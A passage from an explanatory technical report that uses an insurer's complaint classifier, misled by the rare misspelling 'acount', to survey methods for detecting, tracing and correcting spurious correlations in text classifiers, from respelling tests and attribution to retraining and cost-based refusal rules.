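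The published method most similar to this test comes from research on attacks that swap words to fool a classifier. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) replaces every word that was infrequent in training with a more frequent word of similar meaning, then compares the classifier's output for the two versions. The method flags a text when the difference exceeds a threshold, which controls how many unaltered texts it flags by mistake. For misspellings, it is probably better to choose replacements by similar spelling than by similar meaning, because a word that appears only four times in training has no reliable learned meaning.

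The insurer can also run the respelling test in reverse, by changing "account" to "acount" in letters that the classifier labels as complaints and counting how many become "routine". In the naive Bayes example, every complaint with a confidence below about 95.5% would become a routine letter that no clerk opens. This insertion test needs no live "acount" letters, so developers could have run it before the branch sent its first complaint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used nearly the same measure for image classifiers. They added a mark to pictures outside the class linked to it and counted how many moved into that class. They treated the classifier as dependent on the mark if more than 85% moved, and as free of it if fewer than 10% did.

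*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for suspicious features and the editing. A language model proposes surface patterns in the training texts, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical test selects the patterns associated with one class, and the association must also hold in a second set of data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a third checks that the meaning is unchanged. The pattern counts as used by the classifier only if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated class.

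In a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when "never" was present, but that alone does not prove that a classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns, the system confirmed that BERT used nine and that RoBERTa, a related model, used only six. In a test on judging reviews, it found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used. It would not have discovered "acount", because the search started from 5,000 training texts, and a sample of that size would contain an average of 0.2 letters with that misspelling. The editing step would still work on a token that somebody had already picked.

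### A second opinion

The insurer can run a different model on the same letters and examine those on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 2% of the 300,000 letters filed automatically as routine, clerks would need 100 hours to read all 6,000, and at most 90 of those would be "acount" letters.

The disagreements are far more useful when sorted by token. If the second model classifies the "acount" letters correctly, it disagrees with the classifier on all 90. For a harmless token, the two models would disagree on five letters out of five only about once in 300 million times, if disagreements are independent.

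Comparing the classifier with a second model depends on the second model not having the same fault. A character-level classifier may recognise "complant" from its letters, but if the developers train it on the same 100,000 letters, it can learn from the same four examples that "acount" goes with "routine". A general language model that never saw the insurer's labels would not have learned that link from them, though it may still share other weaknesses, such as a tendency to classify very polite complaints as routine. With two classes, two wrong models always give the same answer, so disagreement reveals an error only when the second model is right. Disagreement exposes 81 of the 90 misfiled letters if the second model is wrong on 10% of them, but only nine if it is wrong on 90%.

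Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so a more accurate second model will not necessarily make errors independent of the first's.

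*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The best model was therefore wrong on 9.5% of the questions and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on about 83% of the best model's errors. For an insurer, this makes disagreement between models more useful for choosing which letters to check than for deciding their class. The drawback is that, with 15 models, at least one will often disagree with a correct answer too.

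A second model's answers can also serve as provisional labels for estimating the error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many such labels with a few true ones. In its basic form, the calculation is:

estimated error rate = error rate on all letters by the provisional labels + (true error rate − error rate by the provisional labels) on the letters that people checked

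The correction removes the bias that a poor second model would introduce. Their system raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of the error rate exceeds the normal rate by more than a tolerated amount, which limits the chance of a false alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier monitoring methods, including those based on disagreement, for lacking this protection when the data changes harmlessly. The protection is valuable when monitoring the classifier as a whole, but it does not help detect the errors caused by "acount", which raise the overall error rate by far less than any tolerance the insurer was likely to set.

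### Distance from the training data

Another group of methods measures how unusual a letter is. Two from 2026 show what this involves.

X-MAP, Zhang and colleagues' method for comparing the reasons behind predictions, starts with SHAP, a standard technique for dividing a prediction's score among the words. It keeps the 200 most important features for each class, and a second technique groups features that tend to contribute together into ten topics. Each message then has a profile showing how much of its score comes from each topic, such as prizes or urgent requests. X-MAP averages the profiles of correctly classified messages in each class and measures how far each new message's profile is from the average for its predicted class. Calculating the averages requires true labels, but labels collected earlier are enough.

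With logistic regression on text messages, the average departure was 0.21 for correctly identified spam and 0.55 for legitimate messages mislabelled as spam. For messages labelled legitimate, it was 0.05 when the label was right and 0.12 when it was wrong. The second gap is the relevant one here. To catch 95% of the spam that the classifier had passed as legitimate, the basic version of the method would also have rejected about 36% of the correct predictions. At the same rate, clerks would have to review 108,000 correctly filed letters out of the insurer's 300,000 routine ones.

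The team also used X-MAP to restore messages that a confidence-based filter had rejected. With logistic regression, it restored about 94% of the correct predictions and 15% of the errors. With naive Bayes, it restored 76% of the errors. The ranking formula gives less weight to rare features, so "acount" would have little effect on the ranking even if the team had left rare words in its data.

Suresh and colleagues use the sparse autoencoder with which they found extra active features in misspelt stories. It also tries to rebuild the model's internal activity from those features, and the result tends to be less accurate for unusual text. Their energy score adds this error to a measure of how strong and how rare the active features are:

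energy score = (rebuilding error ÷ its median in training) + the sum over active features of strength × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of training examples on which the feature was active. A feature active on half of them adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

The team compared the score with two older measures on the same kind of stories, using the same small model trained on clean text. Each figure is the chance that a story with errors scores higher than a clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

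| Measure | 20% of words misspelt | 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance (distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for its spread) | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (the model's uncertainty) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

An alarm set two standard deviations above the training average flagged 99.8% of the altered stories, in which 80% of the words were misspelt, and 2.3% of the clean ones. At three standard deviations, it flagged 88.6% of the altered stories and 0.2% of the clean ones. At those rates, the alarm would wrongly flag about 23,000 of a million ordinary letters at the lower threshold and about 2,000 at the higher one.

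A single misspelling in a 300-word letter affects 0.3% of the words. The average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half of the words had errors, so if the rise is proportional, one misspelling adds about 0.3 points. That would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between letters. The autoencoder processes the activity token by token, so using the highest value in a letter instead of the average might work better, but the published tests used averages. A classifier trained on real post has also been trained on many misspellings, including this one.

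*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection to these methods. It argues that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in a classifier's internal features is the same as coming from outside the training data, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. An unusual letter is also not necessarily a misclassified one. The insurer's classifier can correctly file a letter about a new medicine even if it is far from the training data. The "acount" letters are close to the training data because their other 299 words are ordinary, yet the classifier gets them wrong. Distance is better suited to finding a whole batch of badly scanned post.

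### Which words drove the prediction

Attribution methods give every word in a document a score for its contribution to the prediction. In naive Bayes the scores are exact, because they are the words' weights. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the methods can only approximate it, and they often give different scores.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested the approximations on classifiers they had trained to rely on known tokens. They inserted artificial tokens that determined the class into copies of training texts, and adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger. The resulting classifiers were almost perfect on test texts where only the inserted tokens indicated the class, while classifiers trained without those tokens scored 50%. The team could therefore be confident about which token mattered, and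 checked how often each method ranked it first. The table shows the range of results across three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | How it scores a word | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's embedding | 37–100% | 99% |
| Gradient times input | the same sensitivity, multiplied by the embedding | 100% | 29–59% |
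| Integrated gradients | sensitivity averaged over steps from a neutral text to the real one | 100% | 69–99% |
| LIME | a simple model fitted to predictions with random words hidden | 100% | 98–100% |

The rankings of the two gradient methods almost reverse between the networks, so a method that worked on one classifier may produce nonsense on another. The table shows good settings for integrated gradients and LIME, and other settings did worse. Results also fell when the class depended on two tokens together. On long film reviews, gradient times input dropped from 100% to 35% for the LSTM. The planted tokens were in about a sixth of the training texts, which makes this test easier than one where they appear in four letters in 100,000. Each result also comes from a single trained model.

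Explanations of a classifier's predictions are much more useful when the reviewer knows which token to look for. Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then examined three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods could highlight the visible marks in pictures that contained them. In pictures without the marks, the explanations gave no clear sign that the classifier was defective. The methods also tended to produce convincing false alarms by highlighting marks that the classifier did not use.

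Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been warned about a possible misleading mark, the median rating for defective classifiers was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without an explanation. Among those who had been warned, only people using a method that tests for a named concept rejected the defective classifier, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposed a common scale for comparing explanations.

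*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) provides the evidence from text closest to the insurer's case. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge film reviews after putting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names were in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Swapping the name linked to the opposite sentiment into a test review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. Names in 0.1% of the reviews, or about 25, were enough for a significant effect. That is still far more frequent than "acount", but much closer to its frequency than most experiments on text. The paper reports accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors would have passed a 95% threshold.

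Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. These heads responded to the name and pushed the prediction towards one class before the network had processed the whole review. Copying the relevant activity from a review with a misleading name into one with a random name reproduced 57% to 69% of the effect. The team used this finding to build an attribution method that traces the heads' early influence on the prediction back to individual words. But they developed it on names they had planted themselves, so it is unclear how well it would find a word nobody suspected.

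Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal. An insurer that inspects explanations for randomly chosen letters will almost never see "acount". Attributions are more useful when a program computes them for every letter and lists the rare tokens that repeatedly outweigh the rest of the text. Azimuth, an error-analysis tool by Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues, similarly shows word clouds of the most influential words in a chosen group of documents. The program's list would still include both "ombudsman" and "acount", as the deletion test did.

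### An order of checks for the insurer

Checks that need only computer time should come first, and checks that rely on a known fact about language should come before those that rely on another model's output.

1. Before each release, developers run the insertion test on every rare training token that is one letter away from a common word. "acount" fails it immediately.
2. Each month, a program corrects the spelling in the automatically filed letters, runs the classifier again and groups the changed predictions by token.
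3. For rare tokens with no obvious correction, the program compares counts with earlier months and applies the deletion test to those that have risen.
4. If deleting a token often changes the class, a language model classifies five of the letters that contain it.
5. Clerks read letters for the tokens that remain.

Distance scores and overall prediction counts can run alongside as a watch for large faults, such as a broken scanner.

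The respelling step would take clerks little time. Suppose that 30,000 of the 600,000 automatically filed letters contain a correctable misspelling, and that correcting it changes the class of 1% of them for no good reason. Clerks could read those 300 letters and the 90 "acount" letters in six and a half hours. If the letters were grouped by token, clerks would need to read only five of the 90.

Clerks are still necessary because none of these signals compares a prediction with the true label. Word counts show only how documents differ from past ones, a second model can also be wrong, and distance shows only how unusual a document is. The respelling test comes closest to proof. If correcting a misspelt word changes the prediction, and the correction was right, then at least one of the two predictions is wrong, but a clerk has to read the document to confirm which.

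A correctly spelt rare word is still the hardest case. If the word has not become more common, and the language model misreads the same letters as the classifier, none of these checks will put it on the clerks' list.

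## Repairing the classifier and limiting the damage

Once clerks have read five letters containing "acount" and found that all five are complaints, the insurer can stop new errors the same day. It should do this first, because finding the cause and retraining the classifier may take weeks.

### Stopping new errors and recovering old ones

The quickest measure is a text rule that runs before the classifier and sends every letter containing "acount" to a clerk, regardless of the classifier's confidence. This adds less than two hours of reading a month. The insurer should also ask the branch to correct its template, but keep the rule afterwards, because old copies of the template may stay in use and other people make the same spelling mistake.

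Suppose the branch began using the template for complaints six months ago. About 540 complaints are now among the routine letters, and a text search for "acount" can find them in minutes. The search has to run on the text the classifier received. Many search programs tolerate spelling mistakes, so they would also return every letter containing "account".

Nobody knows at first when the errors began, so the search should go back further than seems necessary. Going back 18 months would return 1,020 letters, including about 480 from the year before the change that really were routine. Clerks could read all 1,020 in 17 hours, starting with the newest, and would see when the complaints began.

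The search also protects the next version of the classifier. If the insurer trains it on filed letters, the 540 complaints will count as routine. In the naive Bayes example with *a* = 0.01, that would raise the factor for "acount" from 401 to 54,401.

### Finding the letters behind the association

When developers know which word is responsible, they can trace it with a text search of the training data alone. A search for "acount" finds the four letters that contain it, all routine and all from one branch. Tracing is harder when the misclassified letters have no obvious word in common, or when a neural network has formed the association from pieces of several words.

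Influence methods rank training examples by their effect on one prediction. The insurer could measure that effect directly by removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions, but ranking every example this way would take 100,000 retrainings. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that influence functions avoid this retraining by estimating how the model's parameters, and through them the prediction, would shift if one example counted very slightly more in training.

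Removing training documents one at a time can understate their combined effect, as a simple naive Bayes classifier shows. Removing one of the four letters lowers the factor from 401 to 301, and the confidence of the misfiled complaint falls only from 97.6% to 96.8%. Removing all four changes the prediction to "complaint". Each letter appears almost harmless on its own because the other three support the same association.

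The estimates for neural networks are also unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores of three common methods (influence functions, TracIn and TRAK) varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. This is partly because training starts from random weights and processes examples in random batches, so the same data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore propose predicting how the data affects the distribution of outputs over repeated training runs.

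Adding up the scores by source makes them slightly more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) tested this on models for tabular data, across different random seeds and saved versions of each model. With influence functions, a stability score rose from 0.85 for single training tasks to 0.91 for the processes that generated them. With TRAK, it rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The insurer could add up scores by branch, which would group the four letters together. But two methods can each give stable results and still disagree about which examples matter.

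Even when a list of influential letters is correct, someone has to notice what the letters have in common. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, asked nine graduate students to find words the team had planted in film reviews. Each task showed a student ten misclassified reviews with one kind of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Planted words identified | Average time |
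|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Important words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with their important words highlighted | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Students who saw only whole training reviews mostly gave up early. The combined method did best but still failed more than half the time, even though the planted words were far more common than "acount". It also needs test documents that show the fault. A program can do some of the reading by counting which highlighted words recur among the influential examples. In another of the team's tests, on reviews containing a rating such as "8/10", one such count ranked a number among the top five words for 98% of the reviews.

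The team's last step is to confirm the suspicion by editing the text, as in the deletion test. With a classifier for offensive tweets, hiding the word "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets containing it, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen word.

### Adding counterexamples and retraining

The training data lacks complaints that contain "acount". The "acount" letters already in it are labelled correctly, so relabelling them would not help. The archive search found 540 complaints that contain the word, but adding them all would create the opposite fault. "acount" would then multiply the odds of "complaint" by about 135, and a routine letter whose other words favour "routine" by 5 to 1 would go to the complaints pile with 96.4% confidence.

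The aim is to make the word equally common in both classes. The training set has four routine letters with "acount", and the insurer found 480 more in the archive search. If it adds those 480 and 484 of the complaints, the factor becomes 1. All these letters come from the same branch, so its address and the rest of the template are balanced too.

For other faults, there may be no real counterexamples to collect. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes generating them with a program. One of its examples is a negative review of "a free book that sounded boring". Replacing "boring", the word that decides the class, with a word of praise gives a positive review that still contains "free". If a program did this for every review with "free", the word would be equally common in both classes. Turning a routine letter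 into a complaint usually requires changing more than one word, so a clerk should check the results.

Some causes need a different correction. If staff had wrongly labelled four complaints as routine, the developers would fix those labels. If a scanner had turned "claim" into "clairn", they would repair the conversion and apply it to both the training letters and new ones. In each case, they should then retrain the classifier from scratch. When Yang and colleagues instead continued training their networks without the altered images, the networks kept the association.

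Ravuru and Srivastava show a way to retrain a neural network with less work. Their system generates rules to find suspicious patterns, and developers can also use these rules to divide the training data into groups without labelling the groups by hand. For "acount", the four groups would be letters with and without the word in each class. The developers then take the same number of examples from each group and retrain only the last layer of the network.

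In the paper's experiments with sentence pairs, rebalanced training raised accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap by up to 12.58 percentage points. On a collection of online comments, accuracy for the worst-served group was 70.1%, the same as an earlier method had achieved using groups labelled by people. Rebalancing did not help with film reviews, where the classifier was not using the patterns. The method also needs letters in every group, so the insurer could not have used it for "acount" before the archive search, when it had no complaints containing that misspelling.

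Retraining on known errors does little to correct unknown ones. Lippmann and colleagues suggest that this is why relabelled errors reduced later confident errors much less than new examples based on hypotheses did. This limitation matters less for "acount", where future errors are near copies of the known ones, but the repaired classifier can still misclassify a document from another branch that contains "referance".

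The insurer should keep some of the recovered letters out of training and test every future version of the classifier on them before release. If a version classifies all 100 of 100 such complaints correctly, the formula Brom uses gives a 95% probability that its true accuracy on them is above 97%. Letters from one template are weaker evidence than independent ones, however. A permanent test also guards against oversights such as the one that left SpamAssassin's date rule uncorrected for most users.

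### Leaving rare words out

These steps correct how the classifier handles one word. About 5,000 other tokens in the example each occur in four training letters of a single class, and customers will misspell words in new ways. General defences are meant to handle all of these without anyone having to find each one.

The simplest is to ignore every word that occurs in fewer than some minimum number of training letters. A minimum of five removes "acount" and all 5,000 of those tokens. The complaint on the branch's template then gets the label "complaint" with 90.9% confidence and goes to a clerk. A word that occurs in ten routine letters and no complaints would remain, however, with a factor of 1,001. A minimum of 22 would fit better with the exact version of Gardner and colleagues' test, which can flag a completely one-sided word only from about that number. (A stronger L2 penalty also weakens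 rare words, but keeps them.)

Fearn, Weller and Seppi (2021) measured the downside of such filters in *Exploring the Relationship Between Algorithm Performance, Vocabulary, and Run-Time in Text Classification*. They tested four standard classifiers on samples of 100,000 documents. The classifiers had to label Amazon product reviews as positive or negative and identify the year of Associated Press news articles.

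| Collection | Share of vocabulary kept | Accuracy relative to no filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16.4% | 99.7% |
| Amazon | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| Amazon | 0.2% | 96.9% |
| AP News | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| AP News | 0.1% | 99.8% |

Removing 99% of the vocabulary did not significantly change accuracy in either collection, and it shortened training. Accuracy on Amazon fell only with more extreme filters.

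Other researchers report that rare words make standard text classifiers more accurate. Differences in the task could explain much of the disagreement. Reviewers express approval with common words such as "great", so a classifier can do without the unusual ones. A search for news about barley, or for letters about one uncommon medicine, may depend on a few specialised terms. If the insurer dropped rare words, and "ombudsman" and "acount" each occurred in only four letters, it would lose both.

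Accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm from removing words. Misfiling 90 complaints barely lowers it, so it would also barely fall if 90 letters went wrong because the classifier no longer recognised "ombudsman". The insurer should count how many predictions change among letters that contain a removed word.

Pruning doesn't help with "complant", which naive Bayes already ignores. The method is also awkward to apply to language models that split text into pieces, since "acount" may have no token of its own to remove.

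### Correcting the spelling first

A spelling corrector that runs before the classifier turns "acount" into "account" and "complant" into "complaint". This can remove a misleading cue as well as restore missing evidence. The developers have to correct the training letters in the same way, or the classifier will learn from uncorrected text and then classify corrected text.

In experiments by Fearn and colleagues, spelling correction reduced the vocabulary to 57.8% of its original size on Amazon and 65.6% on AP News. Accuracy was 99.4% and 99.7% of the accuracy without correction, so the classifiers did not gain overall. Correction could still greatly improve results for a few hundred letters, but these averages cannot show whether it does.

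Sperduti and Moreo argue that spelling correction does not solve the problem, because some words have no single standard form ("labor" and "labour" are both right) and correction can erase features of dialect. Dialect seldom determines whether a letter is a complaint, so the insurer may not mind losing it. Wrong corrections are a greater risk. With 4.5 million unseen words a month, many of them surnames, medicines and reference codes, a corrector that wrongly changed 1% would introduce 45,000 new errors a month. Most would be harmless, but a wrong correction usually produces a common word, which the classifier handles like any other, and the corrected text doesn't show that the word was changed.

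A list of protected names and medical terms would prevent some of this damage. The insurer could also classify both versions of each letter and send it to a clerk if the labels differ. This uses the respelling test from the monitoring stage to stop a letter before anyone files it.

Misplaced spaces can also defeat a spelling corrector. Bast and colleagues gave the best corrector in their comparison a scanned passage that read "Mqr ymay have k i ssecl John". It produced "Mqr may have k i secl John". After a separate program had repaired the spaces, the same corrector produced "Mary may have kissed John". For badly scanned post, the insurer would therefore need to run a program that repairs spaces and then a spelling corrector before the classifier.

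### Training on misspelt text

Developers can also add misspellings to the training letters and leave new letters unchanged. Suppose "account" occurs in 20,000 letters of each class, a program misspells it in 1% of them, and one in ten of these misspellings is "acount". Each class gains 20 letters containing "acount", and the factor in the naive Bayes example drops from 401 to 1.2. If "complaint" occurs in 10,000 letters, the same program adds about ten copies of "complant", nearly all in letters of the right class.

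The benefit depends on whether the program produces the errors that people later make. The survey by Sperduti and Moreo describes experiments by Heigold and colleagues in which models trained on one kind of artificial misspelling did noticeably worse on other kinds. The survey also describes a study on pairs of sentences in which models still struggled with artificial misspellings after extra training on them. Sperduti and Moreo add that such programs over-represent some types of error, that writing habits change, and that no program can cover every combination of letters.

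Training on artificial misspellings probably helps with natural ones only to the extent that the two are similar. Natural errors may be somewhat easier to handle. In tests on question answering described in the survey, artificial misspellings did slightly more harm than those people made while retyping the questions. To match natural errors more closely, the insurer could use misspellings that clerks have already corrected and, for scanned letters, a table of how often its own scanner confuses each pair of characters. These sources would still be unlikely to reproduce a habit peculiar to one branch.

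The extra work is mainly in training. The classifier runs at the same speed afterwards, and no one has to change the text of new letters.

### Characters, bytes and large language models

Breaking words into pieces can hide how similar two spellings are. The survey reports a comparison of misspelt French words with their correct forms in two French versions of BERT. The average similarity of their token representations was 19% in legal text, 27% in emails and 39% in medical text, where 100% means the representations point in the same direction. Models that process characters or bytes avoid this splitting.

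The evidence for a large gain from character or byte models is weak. In early machine translation tests, which the survey also covers, artificial misspellings significantly harmed both character models and word-piece models. Misspelt stories also disturbed the internal activity of the character model that Suresh and colleagues tested in 2026, though that model had learned only from clean text. Byte models need misspelt training examples too, and they do not protect against "acount" if developers train them on the same four letters.

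Byte models need more computation than word-piece models. A 300-word letter is about 1,700 bytes but perhaps 400 word pieces. In a standard language model, part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so that part would increase about 18-fold.

A larger change is to replace the classifier with a general language model. A model given instructions but no training letters has not learned to link "acount" with "routine", and it can often recognise from the rest of the sentence that "complant" means "complaint". Misspellings would probably still reduce accuracy somewhat, as they did in the tests from 2025 and 2026.

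Language models also have the confidence problem, since the percentages they state are often far too high. If the insurer fine-tunes the new model on its 100,000 old letters, the training data will again include the four "acount" letters. It would be cheaper to keep the small classifier and use the language model only on letters that some other rule selects.

### Refusing to predict

The insurer's 95% threshold is already a rule for refusing to predict. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Science of Rejection*, show how such a threshold follows from costs. They count a correct automatic decision as a gain of 1, sending a document to a person as a loss of 1 and a wrong automatic decision as a loss of *K*. With confidence *c*, the automatic decision is better if:

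*c* − (1 − *c*) × *K* > −1, which means *c* > (*K* − 1) ÷ (*K* + 1)

A threshold of 95% corresponds to *K* = 39, which means the insurer treats a misfiled letter as 39 times as costly as a clerk's time.

The formula assumes that confidence is calibrated. For an "acount" complaint classified with 97.6% confidence, it gives automatic filing an expected value just above zero, better than the −1 for sending the letter to a clerk. The actual value is −39, because the complaint is misfiled. To send this letter to a clerk based on confidence alone, the insurer would have to set *K* above 81, which would also send clerks every other letter with confidence between 95% and 97.6%. With *a* = 0.0001, the confidence would be 99.98%, and hardly any usable threshold would be high enough to catch the letter.

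A better rule would identify the groups of documents for which the confidence is unreliable. Sayin and colleagues suggest collecting reports of failures from the people affected, having people describe what the failures have in common, and building the refusal rule from those descriptions. The text rule for "acount" is a very small example of such a rule. But reports arrive only after the damage is done, while developers can check the training data in advance for tokens with little evidence behind them.

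Rarity on its own is too broad a criterion. The insurer's letters contain an average of 4.5 unseen words each. If these are scattered at random, 99% of letters contain at least one, and a rule that refused them all would leave almost nothing to automate. The rule has to ask whether the rare tokens make a difference:

file automatically only if the class is the same, and the confidence above 95%, both with and without the rare tokens

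The complaint on the branch's template fails this test, so it goes to a clerk. A letter full of routine phrases stays above 95% either way, so the classifier can file it even if it contains several unusual surnames.

The rule's effect depends on how many letters are classified with high confidence because of a rare token. The 5,000 one-sided tokens that each appear in four training letters should occur about 200,000 times in total in a million new letters, so about 18% of letters should contain at least one. Suppose that one in ten of the automatically filed letters with such a token would fail the rule.

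| Letters refused | Extra letters a month | Clerks' time |
|---|---|---|
| Any letter with an unseen word | about 593,000 | 9,900 hours |
| Any letter with a one-sided token from four training letters | about 109,000 | 1,800 hours |
| Only those whose decision depends on such a token | about 11,000 | 180 hours |
| Only letters with "acount" | 90 | 1.5 hours |

Clerks already spend about 6,700 hours a month on the 400,000 letters below the threshold, so 180 more hours would add less than 3%. Including tokens with other low counts would raise the figure, and the one-in-ten share is a guess that the insurer would have to check against its own post. The classifier would have labelled many of the refused letters correctly, including complaints that it recognised only by the word "ombudsman".

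This rule does not stop the friendly letter with "complant", because naive Bayes gives the same answer with and without the word. The respelling comparison does stop it. The defences therefore differ in which of the three routes to a confident error they block:

| Defence | Rare token learned from a few letters of one class ("acount") | Misspelling hides the decisive word ("complant") | Token with no stable learned meaning |
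|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping rare words | yes, below the minimum count | no | yes, if the model reads whole words |
| Spelling correction | yes, if it is a misspelling | yes, if the correction is right | only for misspellings |
| Training on artificial misspellings | partly | yes, for errors like those added | partly |
| Character or byte model | no | often, with suitable training | mostly |
| General language model without the insurer's letters | yes | often, if the context helps | often |
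| Refusal when rare tokens decide | yes | no | yes |

The refusal rule and the respelling comparison together are probably the best value for the insurer. The comparison adds about six and a half hours a month at the rates assumed earlier, and the two checks cover all three routes without changing the text that the classifier files. A language model could then read the 11,000 refused letters first, so that clerks read only those where its label differs from the classifier's, plus a sample of the rest.
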